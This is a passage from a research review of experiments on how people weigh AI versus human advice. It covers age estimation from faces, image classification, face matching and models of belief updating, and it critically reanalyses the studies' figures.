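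Other evidence on faces suggests that people who find a task harder do take more advice. In Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025), *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, 177 Australians judged the ages of 24 faces and saw advice with no source named. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.54. The weight was higher among people who rated the task as more difficult and among those whose initial estimates were further from the advice, which is how Phillips and colleagues measured actual difficulty.

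That measure has a drawback. Schultze and colleagues found that the gap between the advice and the initial estimate itself affects the weight of advice. People with larger gaps may therefore give advice more weight whether or not they found the face harder to judge.

The same problem affects the crowd photographs. People's initial guesses were further from the correct answer on hard photographs, and in the first two experiments the advice was the correct answer. Bogert and colleagues adjusted for accuracy by ranking people against others judging the same photograph, but this doesn't remove the difference in accuracy between hard and easy photographs. Some of the 0.150 may therefore be due to the distance between the initial guess and the advice. Researchers could check by setting the advice at a fixed percentage from each initial estimate, as Schultze and colleagues did, and varying only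 how hard the photograph is.

Difficulty doesn't always increase reliance either. The same 177 people found it harder to rate how trustworthy each face looked than to judge its age, but they gave advice on trustworthiness a weight of only 0.39. A trustworthiness rating has no correct answer, so perhaps they saw less reason to change theirs.

### Whether to use advice, and how far to follow it

An average weight of advice doesn't show how many people changed their estimates at all. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to use the advice (activation) and, if they do, how far to move their estimate towards it (integration). Labelling the advice as AI or human seems to affect only whether people use it.

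In one experiment, 147 people looked at 32 paintings and said which of two art periods each came from. In another, 94 people looked at 32 photographs and said which of two American cities each showed. Both groups answered on a slider from definitely one option to definitely the other. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, sometimes shifted along the scale, and was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Everyone read that the advice was 80% accurate. The researchers counted someone as using the advice if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length. They ran the same test for judgments of sarcasm in online comments and of people's incomes, which participants judged from details such as education and age.

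| Task | Who participants thought was better | Used advice: AI label | Used advice: human label | Accuracy gain: AI label | Accuracy gain: human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art periods | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% | 11.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Cities | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% | 6.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Sarcasm | People | 34.0% | 39.8% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Income | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% | 3.5 points | 2.4 points |

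The AI label increased the use of advice in the three tasks where participants expected AI to do better, and reduced it in the one where they expected people to do better. Individual participants who thought their adviser was the better one for the task were also more likely to change their answers, but when they did, the changes were no larger. Among people who changed their answers, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels in the size of the change.

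The two stages are a useful way to describe the results, but people who left the slider in place hadn't necessarily ignored the advice. People were much less likely to move it when the advice favoured the answer they had already chosen. Some were already near the end of the scale, and others may have taken the advice as confirmation, as the students in Schultze's study did.

The role of beliefs is also less certain than the table suggests. The researchers asked about beliefs after the tasks, which could have changed them, although a check on a small group found no systematic change between the start and the end. For the paintings, the connection between beliefs and use of the advice disappeared when the researchers described the same advice as 65% or 95% accurate.

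They then tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy skin lesions. The advice came from a real image-recognition network that was right on 83.3% of the lesions. With the AI label, the dermatologists changed their answer on 29.7% of images, and their accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0%. With the human label, they changed their answer on 29.8%, and their accuracy rose from 67.9% to 74.2%. The label made no visible difference, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one for paintings. Under either label, accuracy rose by only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the dermatologists had always followed the advice. Dermatologists with more years of practice used the advice less.

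Vodrahalli and colleagues say the dermatologists' results agree in direction with the lay participants' results, but the result for beliefs about whether AI or humans are better went the opposite way. That estimate is very uncertain, so the experiment neither supports nor undermines the idea that these beliefs determine whether doctors use advice.

### Why the label matters

If people think an algorithm is more accurate than other people, it is sensible for them to give its advice more weight. The person in the earlier crowd example, whose typical error is 15, should give a weight of 0.50 to advice from an equally accurate adviser and 0.60 to advice from one with a typical error of 13. So someone who assumes that algorithms count a little better than other people do would show a label effect about as large as the 0.108 in the first crowd experiment, even without any special liking for algorithms.

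Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied a related belief, how confident an adviser seems to be. Participants watched another person or a machine decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident it seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The same statistical model generated the choices for both, so the person and the machine performed equally well. In the first experiment, 113 participants gave the machine, shown as a robot, an average rating of 54 and the person 46. The gap was just as large when the machine was described only as "a computer algorithm", with no picture. It narrowed as participants watched more choices, so the label probably matters most to people who have seen little of the adviser's work.

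In Colombatto and Fleming's fifth experiment, 52 participants chose a patch, saw the choice of a person or an algorithm, and could then change their own. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants who disagreed with the adviser switched more often for the algorithm, with odds nearly four times as high. But the reported switching rates are inconsistent. The overall rate is given as 29.5% of disagreements, while the averages from the statistical model, read as log-odds, correspond to about 87% for the algorithm and 61% for the person. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence on how much the label affects advice-taking.

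Participants did not attribute extra confidence to machines when the task was to name the emotion on a face. They rated whichever agent they watched second as more confident, and there was no overall difference between the person and the algorithm. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people think machines are good at detecting patterns but not at reading emotions. To test whether such beliefs affect perceived confidence, they showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, then made the two equally accurate. Participants still rated the algorithm that had done better at first as more confident, giving it an average of 59 against 55 for the other.

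This shows that beliefs about accuracy can change how confident an adviser seems. The experiment doesn't show that these beliefs explain the difference between human and machine advisers, because both advisers were algorithms and no participants took advice.

People do not always prefer human advice, even for more personal judgements. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 286 people read about a man or woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable the man or woman would find that date. They gave advice a weight of 0.38 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.26 when it was labelled as coming from 48 people. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict this result, and the researchers on average expected the human advice to receive more weight.

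### Has the preference lasted?

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. Colombatto and Fleming's pattern-detection experiment found a preference for advice from algorithms, although they planned the experiment in April 2023. Two other studies found little or no preference.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, showed X-rays of limbs to lay people, together with advice on whether a bone was broken. Participants pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. In the first experiment, 46 people saw advice labelled as coming from AI or from other participants, and agreed with both equally often. In the second, another 46 saw advice labelled as coming from AI or from trained radiologists. The only difference in agreement was on unbroken bones with correct advice, where they agreed with the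 radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88%.

Participants responded more slowly to advice labelled as AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing builds up until one reaches a threshold. The thresholds were generally a little higher for AI advice, which they interpret as extra caution and call algorithm aversion. If so, the aversion was very mild, since it delayed responses by less than a tenth of a second and hardly changed the answers, even when the comparison was with expert radiologists.

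Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, tested in 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, tested in 2022. Each person saw ten aircraft for a few seconds each and identified them as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with the AI label and 6.1% with the human label, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The overall rates in the study's summary table are about twice as high, so the comparison between labels is more reliable than the rates themselves. In the full 2022 survey of 9,000 people, the differences between versions of the advice were significant, which suggests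 that a small preference for AI may exist but takes a very large sample to detect.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the cadets' lower rate of switching to military education and experience with AI, but a simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to follow any adviser. They still switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

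Differences between tasks may explain some of the mixed results. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026), a study of sports forecasts, describes a framework in which people prefer an algorithm only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for the answer to be personal. Counting a crowd meets both conditions for many people, while reading an X-ray may not. The dating experiment fits this framework less well, because participants gave the algorithm more weight even though the prediction was about one person's tastes.

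Whether a study detects an effect of the label also depends on how participants answer. Participants in the recent studies sorted images into categories, while the clearest preferences for algorithms appeared when people estimated a number. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a bone is broken, and the advice is 60%. If labelling the advice as AI raises the weight they give it from 0.3 to 0.4, their final estimate moves from 39% to 42%. Both estimates are below 50%, so they would still answer that the bone is not broken, and a study that only counts agreement with the advice would miss the effect.

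## Experiments on judging age from photographs

Two teams of economists showed people photographs of faces and asked how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, that each person was over 21. Both teams used the same 160 photographs and the same AI model, but they presented its advice differently. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed the AI's own probability next to the face and did not ask for an initial estimate. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked for an initial estimate, told participants only whether the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and let them revise their answer. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information, in this case the AI.)

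### The photographs and the AI

Half of the people in the photographs were aged 16 to 19 and half 23 to 26. After two pilots, Caplin and colleagues removed photographs that nearly everyone judged correctly or that most people got wrong. From the rest they chose 160 on which the AI's probabilities were well calibrated. This selection left room for both people and the AI to contribute, but the accuracy figures apply to these photographs and not to faces in general.

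The AI was a face-age model published in 2018. It gives a score to every possible age, and the researchers added up the scores for ages above 21 to get a probability. When they counted anything above 50% as "over 21", the model was right on about 76% of the photographs. Newer software is more accurate. NIST, the US standards agency, found in 2014 that the best program was off by 4.3 years on average. In NIST's February 2026 results, one program was off by only 2.5 years for South Asian women, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

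### Why people who know they are weak gain most

Caplin and colleagues recruited 732 people online. Of these, 493 saw the AI's probability on half the photographs, and 239 never saw it. Everyone judged the other 80 photographs unaided, and the researchers used those answers to measure each person's ability and calibration.

Ability was the share of photographs on which the person's probability was on the correct side of 50%. The calibration measure compared that share with the person's average confidence, treating answers of 90% and 10% as equally confident. Someone who averages 80% confidence and is right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. A smaller gap in either direction means better calibration. Because the measure compares averages, a person who is overconfident about hard faces and underconfident about easy ones can still score well.

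The AI's advice raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%. This was still below the AI's own accuracy, and 68% of the people who saw the advice would have done better by copying it every time.

Less able people gained more from the advice, and among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. The table shows figures from Caplin and colleagues' regression for four hypothetical participants, each one standard deviation above or below average in ability and in calibration.

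| Participant | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able, well calibrated | 62.2% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| Less able, badly calibrated | 61.8% | 68.8% | 7.0 |
| More able, well calibrated | 70.1% | 75.5% | 5.4 |
| More able, badly calibrated | 69.8% | 72.4% | 2.6 |

With advice, a less able person who knows their limits almost catches up with a more able person who doesn't.

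Bad calibration in this experiment nearly always meant overconfidence. Without advice, 79.5% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. In their appendix, Caplin and colleagues report that advice raised accuracy by 13.6 points on photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 17.4 points on those it got wrong. The gain from correct advice was 2.5 points smaller for each standard deviation of overconfidence. Overconfident people may also have lost less accuracy from wrong advice, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Since the AI was usually right, resisting its advice made them less accurate overall.

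Overconfident people could gain less from the advice even if they gave it as much weight as anyone else. Suppose the AI estimates a 20% chance that someone is over 21, and the person is actually younger. Two people who would have said 65% and 95% without advice each move halfway to the AI's figure. The first ends at 42.5%, which counts as correct, and the second at 57.5%, which counts as wrong. Without initial estimates for the photographs that came with advice, the researchers can't tell how much of the difference arises this way rather than from reluctance to follow the AI.

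### How far miscalibration limits the levelling effect

Because the AI helped less able people more, it narrowed the differences between participants. Caplin and colleagues measured this with the interquartile range, the gap between the people a quarter of the way from the top and from the bottom. The AI reduced this gap by 34%, from 5.84 points to 3.86. They calculated that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, the gap would be 5.80 points without AI and 2.30 with it, which is 61% below the original 5.84.

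Better calibration would have this effect because less able people also tended to be worse calibrated, so they missed more of the available help. Part of that link comes from how calibration is measured, because if two people are equally confident, the less accurate one is by definition more overconfident.

The 34% and the 61% describe accuracy predicted by the regression, so they leave out differences between people that ability and calibration don't explain. The 61% also assumes that calibration causes the larger gains. The researchers could randomize who saw the AI but not who was well calibrated, and well-calibrated people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work. Adjusting for scores on a short reasoning test barely changed the result, which rules out one such explanation.

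Caplin and colleagues published the study in *Management Science* in 2025. In a summary by the publisher, INFORMS, titled *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), Martin calls calibration a skill that even short training can improve, but the experiment included no such training.

### Beliefs before and after a recommendation

The 377 participants in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues gave 60,252 usable pairs of initial and final estimates. Accuracy was 61.8% before the advice and 66.2% after it, compared with 76.3% for the AI alone. This gain of 4.4 percentage points is smaller than the 6.9-point gain in the earlier experiment. The reason may be that a one-line recommendation carries less information than a probability, or that people defend an estimate they have already committed to, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered.

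Participants initially disagreed with the AI on 37.5% of the photographs. Given the accuracy figures, the AI must have been right in roughly seven out of ten of these disagreements. Always switching to its answer would have raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. The actual gain was about what participants would have achieved by switching in 30% of disagreements, equally often whether the AI was right or wrong.

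In 78.6% of all pairs, the final estimate was the same as the initial one, often because the AI had agreed with it. Even if people kept every estimate that the AI agreed with, they must also have kept their estimate in at least 43% of disagreements. Thirty-two participants never changed an estimate, though their initial estimates were no more accurate than other people's.

When people did respond to disagreement, those who had been almost certain moved furthest on average. People who put the probability that the person was over 21 at 10% or less, then read "more likely over 21", raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32%, a rise of 29 percentage points. Those who started at 90% or more and read "more likely under 21" fell from 98% to 78%, a drop of 20 points. People who started within ten points of 50% moved by about 8 points when the AI disagreed. When the AI agreed with a nearly certain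 estimate, the average change was less than 1 point.

A final estimate of 0.32 still means "probably under 21", so it would count as overriding the AI if answers were recorded only as yes or no. People can therefore shift their beliefs a lot and still often be counted as overriding the AI. Since so many estimates did not change at all, the average of 0.32 probably reflects large shifts by a minority of people.

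### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most people. With each recommendation, these participants also saw how often the AI was right about people over 21 (83%) and people under 21 (70%). The other half received no information about its accuracy.

The information made almost no difference. Both groups left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged, and their final accuracy was 66.3% with the information and 66.1% without it. The informed group may not have absorbed it. When asked at the end how often the AI had been right, they said 68% on average, and the uninformed group said 67%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people would do if they believed the 76% figure.

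It is also not certain which version of the AI's rates the informed group read. A screenshot in the appendix gives them by the AI's answer instead of by the person's true age. Of the people the AI classed as over 21, 73% were over 21, as were 20% of those it classed as under 21. Both versions describe the same AI, given that half of the people in the photographs were over 21. But the screenshot's version could tempt participants to adopt 73% as their answer and ignore what they had seen in the face.

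### What Bayes' rule would recommend

Given the disclosed rates, we can calculate how far people should have moved using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The AI labels about 83% of people who are over 21 as "over 21", along with about 30% of those who are not. An "over 21" label should therefore multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 83/30, or about 2.8.

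Someone who starts at a probability of 0.45 has odds of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Multiplying these by 2.8 gives odds of about 2.3, or a probability of 0.69. Someone who starts at a probability of 0.025 has odds of 0.026, which rise to 0.07, also a probability of about 0.07. When the AI's answer is "under 21", the odds should be multiplied by 17/70, or 0.24.

| Advice | Initial estimate | Average final estimate | Bayes' rule |
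|---|---|---|---|
| Over 21 | 0.025 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Over 21 | about 0.45 | about 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Under 21 | about 0.55 | about 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Under 21 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

By this standard, people moved too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain.

The calculation assumes that, within each true age group, the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. But the two agreed on 62.5% of the photographs, more than the roughly 56% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In the experiment by Caplin and colleagues, unaided participants were right on 70% of the photographs the AI got right but only 53% of those it got wrong. The AI is therefore more likely to be wrong about faces that people find hard, and its advice on them deserves less weight than its overall record suggests. If the AI were right only 65% of the time on these faces, an estimate of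 0.45 should rise to 0.60. The actual average of 0.53 would be right only if the AI's accuracy on them were about 58%. People who were unsure probably did adjust their estimates too little, though by less than the table suggests.

The figures for nearly certain people have a different weakness, because they rely on people's stated certainty being accurate. If one in seven of the photographed people given a 0.025 probability of being over 21 really were over 21, the correct probability after the AI said "over 21" would be 0.32, which is where participants ended up on average. That error rate is plausible, given how overconfident people were about the same photographs in the earlier experiment. Kovach and colleagues also calculate that a Bayesian revision would have improved estimates most when the AI contradicted a nearly certain belief. People who seemed to overreact may therefore have become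 more accurate, even though their revisions were inconsistent with their own stated beliefs.

### Three models of how people revise a belief

Kovach and colleagues tested three models of how people get from the initial estimate to the final one.

The quasi-Bayesian model assumes that people use Bayes' rule but give the evidence and their own starting belief more or less weight than they should. Economists had already used this kind of model to describe how radiologists under-weight AI predictions. In the age experiment, the best-fitting version gives the AI's advice about half the weight it should have.

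The other two models are meant for advice from a "black box", a system whose workings the person doesn't understand. To use Bayes' rule, a person has to know how often the advice would be "over 21" for people who are over 21 and for people who aren't. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, argue that people often can't know this, so they can't apply the rule even though they can understand what the advice means.

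*Learning from a Black Box* (Ke, Wu and Zhao, 2022) proposes the contraction rule, in which a person turns the advice into a specific belief and moves part of the way toward it, depending on how much they trust the adviser. In the best fit to the age experiment, people treat "more likely over 21" as a probability of 0.85 and move 0.30 of the way toward it. This fraction is the weight of advice, except that the researchers have to infer the number that the advice stands for.

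In Dominiak and colleagues' model of inertial updating, people change their belief only if it conflicts with the advice. "More likely over 21" is compatible with any probability from 0.5 to 1, so someone at 0.8 keeps their belief. Someone at 0.2 moves part of the way to 0.5, the nearest compatible belief. In a more flexible version, a person may take "more likely" to mean at least 0.6 or 0.7. If the AI gave an exact probability instead, inertial updating would reduce to a constant weight of advice. The contraction rule would too, if trust in the AI did not depend on its advice.

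This table shows what each model predicts after "more likely over 21", calculated from the values that fitted the whole data set best.

| Initial estimate | People's average | Quasi-Bayesian | Contraction | Inertial | Inertial, flexible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | about 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

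The quasi-Bayesian model fits worst because it multiplies odds. This moves a belief near 0.5 far and a belief near 0 or 1 hardly at all, which is the opposite of what people did when the AI disagreed with them. Giving the evidence more weight would improve the fit for a belief of 0.025 but worsen it for a belief of 0.45. The quasi-Bayesian model captures 42% of the predictable variation in final estimates, compared with 91% for both the contraction rule and basic inertial updating and 95% for the flexible version. Allowing the AI's mistakes to be related to people's own improves the quasi-Bayesian model slightly, but it still fits worst.

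The contraction rule predicts that someone at 0.95 will drop to 0.92 after advice that agrees with them, but people did not do this. Basic inertial updating avoids this error with a single adjustable number, but it can never move anyone across 0.5, so it can't explain any of the yes-or-no answers that changed after advice. The flexible version can explain these changes for people who start above about 0.37.

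Even inertial updating doesn't explain how often people left their estimates unchanged. Kovach and colleagues say that the observed rate of 78.6% is within the range the model allows, 56% to 85%, but that range covers every possible level of agreement between people and the AI. At the actual level of agreement, basic inertial updating predicts only about 63%, plus a few points for the participants who never changed an estimate. The models describe the average response well, but they don't separate the decision to use the advice from the decision about how far to move, a distinction Vodrahalli and colleagues made.

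When the researchers fitted the three basic models to each participant separately, no single model predicted best for everyone. The quasi-Bayesian model did best for 38% of participants, the contraction rule for 34% and inertial updating for 28%. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop inertial updating, but the team planned the comparison in advance and tested the models on data not used to fit them. They added the contraction rule later.

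### Self-confidence and belief in the AI

People gave the AI's advice more weight if they thought it was more accurate, and less if they were more confident in their own initial estimates. In the flexible inertial model, the average weight on the AI's advice was 0.34. This weight was 0.034 higher for every ten points of belief in the AI's accuracy and 0.028 lower for every ten points of self-confidence. Kovach and colleagues asked about these beliefs only after the task, so some people may have reported high confidence because they had ignored the AI 160 times.

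The link with self-confidence is compatible with the finding that nearly certain people changed their estimates most when contradicted. The survey asked how sure people were of their estimates in general, whereas that finding is about how sure they were of a particular face. Someone who is confident overall can still change an estimate a lot on the occasional face where the AI strongly disagrees.

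Kovach and colleagues suggest that overconfidence does harm in two ways, by distorting people's initial estimates and by reducing the weight they give to advice. If so, helping people judge their own accuracy should improve their use of AI. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, which tested judgements of moving dots, also reports that people with better insight into their own performance came closer to using advice optimally.

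Attempts to improve that insight have had limited success. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tried three ways of calibrating people's self-confidence and found both advantages and limitations when people then worked with an AI. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), earlier exercises such as imagining how one might be wrong or treating an answer as a bet are useful but not sufficient on their own. The paper also found that confidence matched accuracy less closely among people who had asked a generative AI for advice.

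*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that when people worked with an AI, their self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, falling for some who started above it and rising for some who started below. This can improve an overconfident person's calibration when the AI is less confident than they are, but it can also worsen a well-calibrated person's, since the AI's confidence doesn't measure that person's ability.

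### Guessing an age in years

In an earlier experiment, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020, *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*) had 1,058 people guess the age itself, divided among several versions of the task. Unaided guesses were off by 10.0 years on average and the AI's by 8.5. People who saw the AI's guess next to the photograph were off by 8.4 years, so they did about as well as the AI alone but showed no clear complementarity.

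The researchers had chosen equal numbers of faces on which the AI had been more accurate and less accurate than earlier human guesses. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart, and followed the AI only where it was more accurate, would have beaten it easily. Instead, seeing the AI's guess helped people on faces they judged inaccurately, but could make their estimates worse on faces they judged accurately and the AI did not.

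In three other versions, the average error was 8.0 years. One showed the AI's guess as a range of ages, one introduced the AI as a fallible teammate called Pat, and one highlighted the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI. Their advantage over the plain guess could have been due to chance. The highlighting seems to have done little to help people judge when to trust the AI. When Chu and colleagues highlighted random areas in the background instead, people's estimates stayed about as close to the AI's guesses, and people still rated these explanations 4.7 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, compared with 5.4 for the real ones.

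Chu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI's guess. Among the 75 most accurate participants, about 28% said they had started from the AI's number, while 22% said they had formed their own guess first and then adjusted it. The weight of advice describes only the second approach. For people who start from the AI's number, a more useful measure is how far they move from it when the face looks older or younger than the AI guessed.

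## Experiments that vary the AI's accuracy, its stated confidence and the timing of advice

Each of the age experiments used a single AI, so none could show whether people rely less on a less accurate one. Other researchers have varied the AI's actual accuracy, the accuracy they state to participants, or the track record participants see through feedback. Reliance follows feedback most clearly and stated accuracy only weakly. It follows actual accuracy only as far as people can check the answers themselves or learn from the results. Nearly all of these researchers' experiments ask people to sort images into categories.

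### Noisy images with three AI assistants

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had people combine an AI's answers with their own judgement, a step done by computer in the Bayesian model of Steyvers and colleagues. The 132 online participants classified 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, knife and truck. They saw an AI's answer from the start on 192 of the images and worked alone on the other 64. After every image, they saw the correct answer.

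The researchers trained one image-recognition network for different lengths of time to produce three assistants. One was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant worked with only one. The assistant marked its likely categories in green, with darker shades for greater confidence.

Participants' accuracy rose with all three assistants, including the one that was less accurate than people. They came close to an upper bound that the researchers calculated afterwards by counting an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right alone. If a person gets 70 of 100 images right and the AI gets 15 of the other 30, the bound is 85. Someone choosing between the two answers could reach it only by choosing correctly every time.

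Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people did so well because they are experts at recognising everyday objects, had to think about their confidence, and learned from feedback. The experiment didn't vary any of these, so it can't show which mattered. Suggestions of this kind may also be easy to check. Someone who can't name a blurred shape may see at once that it is a bicycle after reading the suggestion "bicycle". The display also often marked several categories, so participants could find the right answer even when the AI's top category was wrong. The bound doesn't account for such cases, so coming close to it doesn't prove that participants made near-perfect use of the advice.

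The researchers also report that participants showed no automation bias. They defined this bias as always choosing the AI's answer, so someone who adopted half of the AI's mistakes would not count as biased. With the two better assistants, participants' accuracy was close to the AI's own, which is consistent with a good deal of uncritical agreement.

### Inferring reliance without an initial answer

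Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built a statistical model to estimate how often people switch to the AI's answer when they see it from the start. It first uses the images that people classify alone to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from these the chance θ that a given person would have been right unaided. It then assumes that people keep any answer that matches the AI's, and switch with probability α when the two differ. This gives two predictions:

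chance of a correct final answer when the AI is right = θ + (1 − θ)α

chance of a correct final answer when the AI is wrong = θ(1 − α)

Suppose someone working alone would get 60% of a certain kind of image right, but gets 84% right when the AI is right. Out of every 100 images, they would have got 40 wrong alone and corrected 24 of those, so α is 24/40, or 0.6. If they are just as willing to switch when the AI is wrong, they give up 60% of their right answers, and their accuracy on those images falls from 60% to 24%.

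In the full model, α can vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which assistant gives the advice. Tejeda and colleagues fitted the model to data from 60 people who saw the advice from the start, then compared the results with data from 75 others who answered before seeing it. The pattern of switching inferred for the first group closely resembled the one observed in the second. People in the experiment used the advice quite effectively.

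The model assumes that everyone forms their own answer before considering the AI's, but some participants in Chu's age experiment said they had not. For such people, α describes the outcome but not how they reached it.

### Showing the AI's confidence

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) describes a follow-up with the same kind of images, in which 135 people answered before seeing the advice. About half then saw the green shading for all the AI's likely categories, and the rest saw only its first choice. Average accuracy rose after advice in every group, but the effect of the shading depended on the assistant.

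| Assistant | Effect of shading on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect of shading on the odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About equal | No clear effect | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

If people with the worst assistant would have been right 70% of the time without the shading, a 23% cut in the odds lowers that to 64%. If those with the best assistant would have been right 80% of the time, a 14% increase in the odds raises that to 82%.

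With the best assistant, the shading reduced switching mainly among people who were confident in their initial answer. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues interpret this as reduced over-reliance, which weakens the earlier claim that people in this task rely on the AI almost ideally. They suspect that the worst assistant's shading did harm because that assistant's confidence was the most poorly calibrated.

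The difference could have other explanations. The shading often added second and third choices, so it gave people more answers to switch to as well as information about confidence. Each combination of assistant and display had only 20 to 24 participants, and the analysis, as described, adjusts for image noise but not for each group's initial ability. A few strong or weak participants could therefore have produced part of the difference.

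### Learning to correct the AI's confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, kept the AI's accuracy at 50% in all four conditions and varied only how its confidence related to its accuracy. In each of 50 rounds, their 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer for the most common colour and its confidence, judged whether the AI was right, and then learned the correct answer. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

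| AI's confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. They had much more trouble when its confidence was reversed, so that high confidence was a bad sign. In that condition, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Most of that 44% had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one.

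Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence c into the participant's belief v that it is right:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, both shift in proportion to how wrong the participant's belief was. In the overconfident condition, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and average w rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. A participant with these average values would at first think an answer the AI gave with 60% confidence had about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end about a 32% chance.

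Under the assumptions the researchers used to generate the scores, the true figure was about 1%. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so sharply that a perfect learner could have scored 97%. Even the "standard" AI was right about 96% of the time when it gave 60% confidence. People would learn more slowly with an ordinary AI, whose right and wrong answers overlap much more in confidence. Participants in the noisy-image follow-up had feedback on 192 images, yet the worst assistant's shading still seems to have misled them.

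People can also rely too much on an AI because it was accurate earlier. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann on face matching, in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person. After a round in which the AI was always right and participants received feedback, they relied on it more and made more errors when it was later wrong.

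### Stated accuracy in face matching

Kokje and colleagues varied the AI's stated accuracy in their first experiment. Their 94 participants judged 192 pairs of faces, a quarter of them without help. For the rest, they saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 93% of the time. The researchers described it as 95% accurate in one block and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in a third. Participants received no feedback.

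For a typical participant and face pair, the regression implies an accuracy of 92.2% without AI, 93.3% with the "70%" AI, 94.0% with the "95%" AI and 94.1% with an AI but no accuracy figure. The paper's abstract highlights that people improved most when they had no accuracy figure, but that advantage was tiny, and the differences between the three AI conditions could easily be due to chance.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right is more informative. These figures also come from the regression.

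| Stated accuracy | Participant's accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 73% |
| 70% | 94.0% | 79% |
| None | 94.8% | 80% |

People seem to have followed the AI slightly more when its stated accuracy was 95% than when it was 70%, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The regression gave some evidence that the effect of stated accuracy depended on whether the AI was right, but no direct comparison between two stated accuracies was significant, and the AI was wrong on only 14 pairs. In a later paper, Kokje and colleagues say that participants in this experiment adjusted their reliance to the stated accuracy, which is more definite than the evidence supports.

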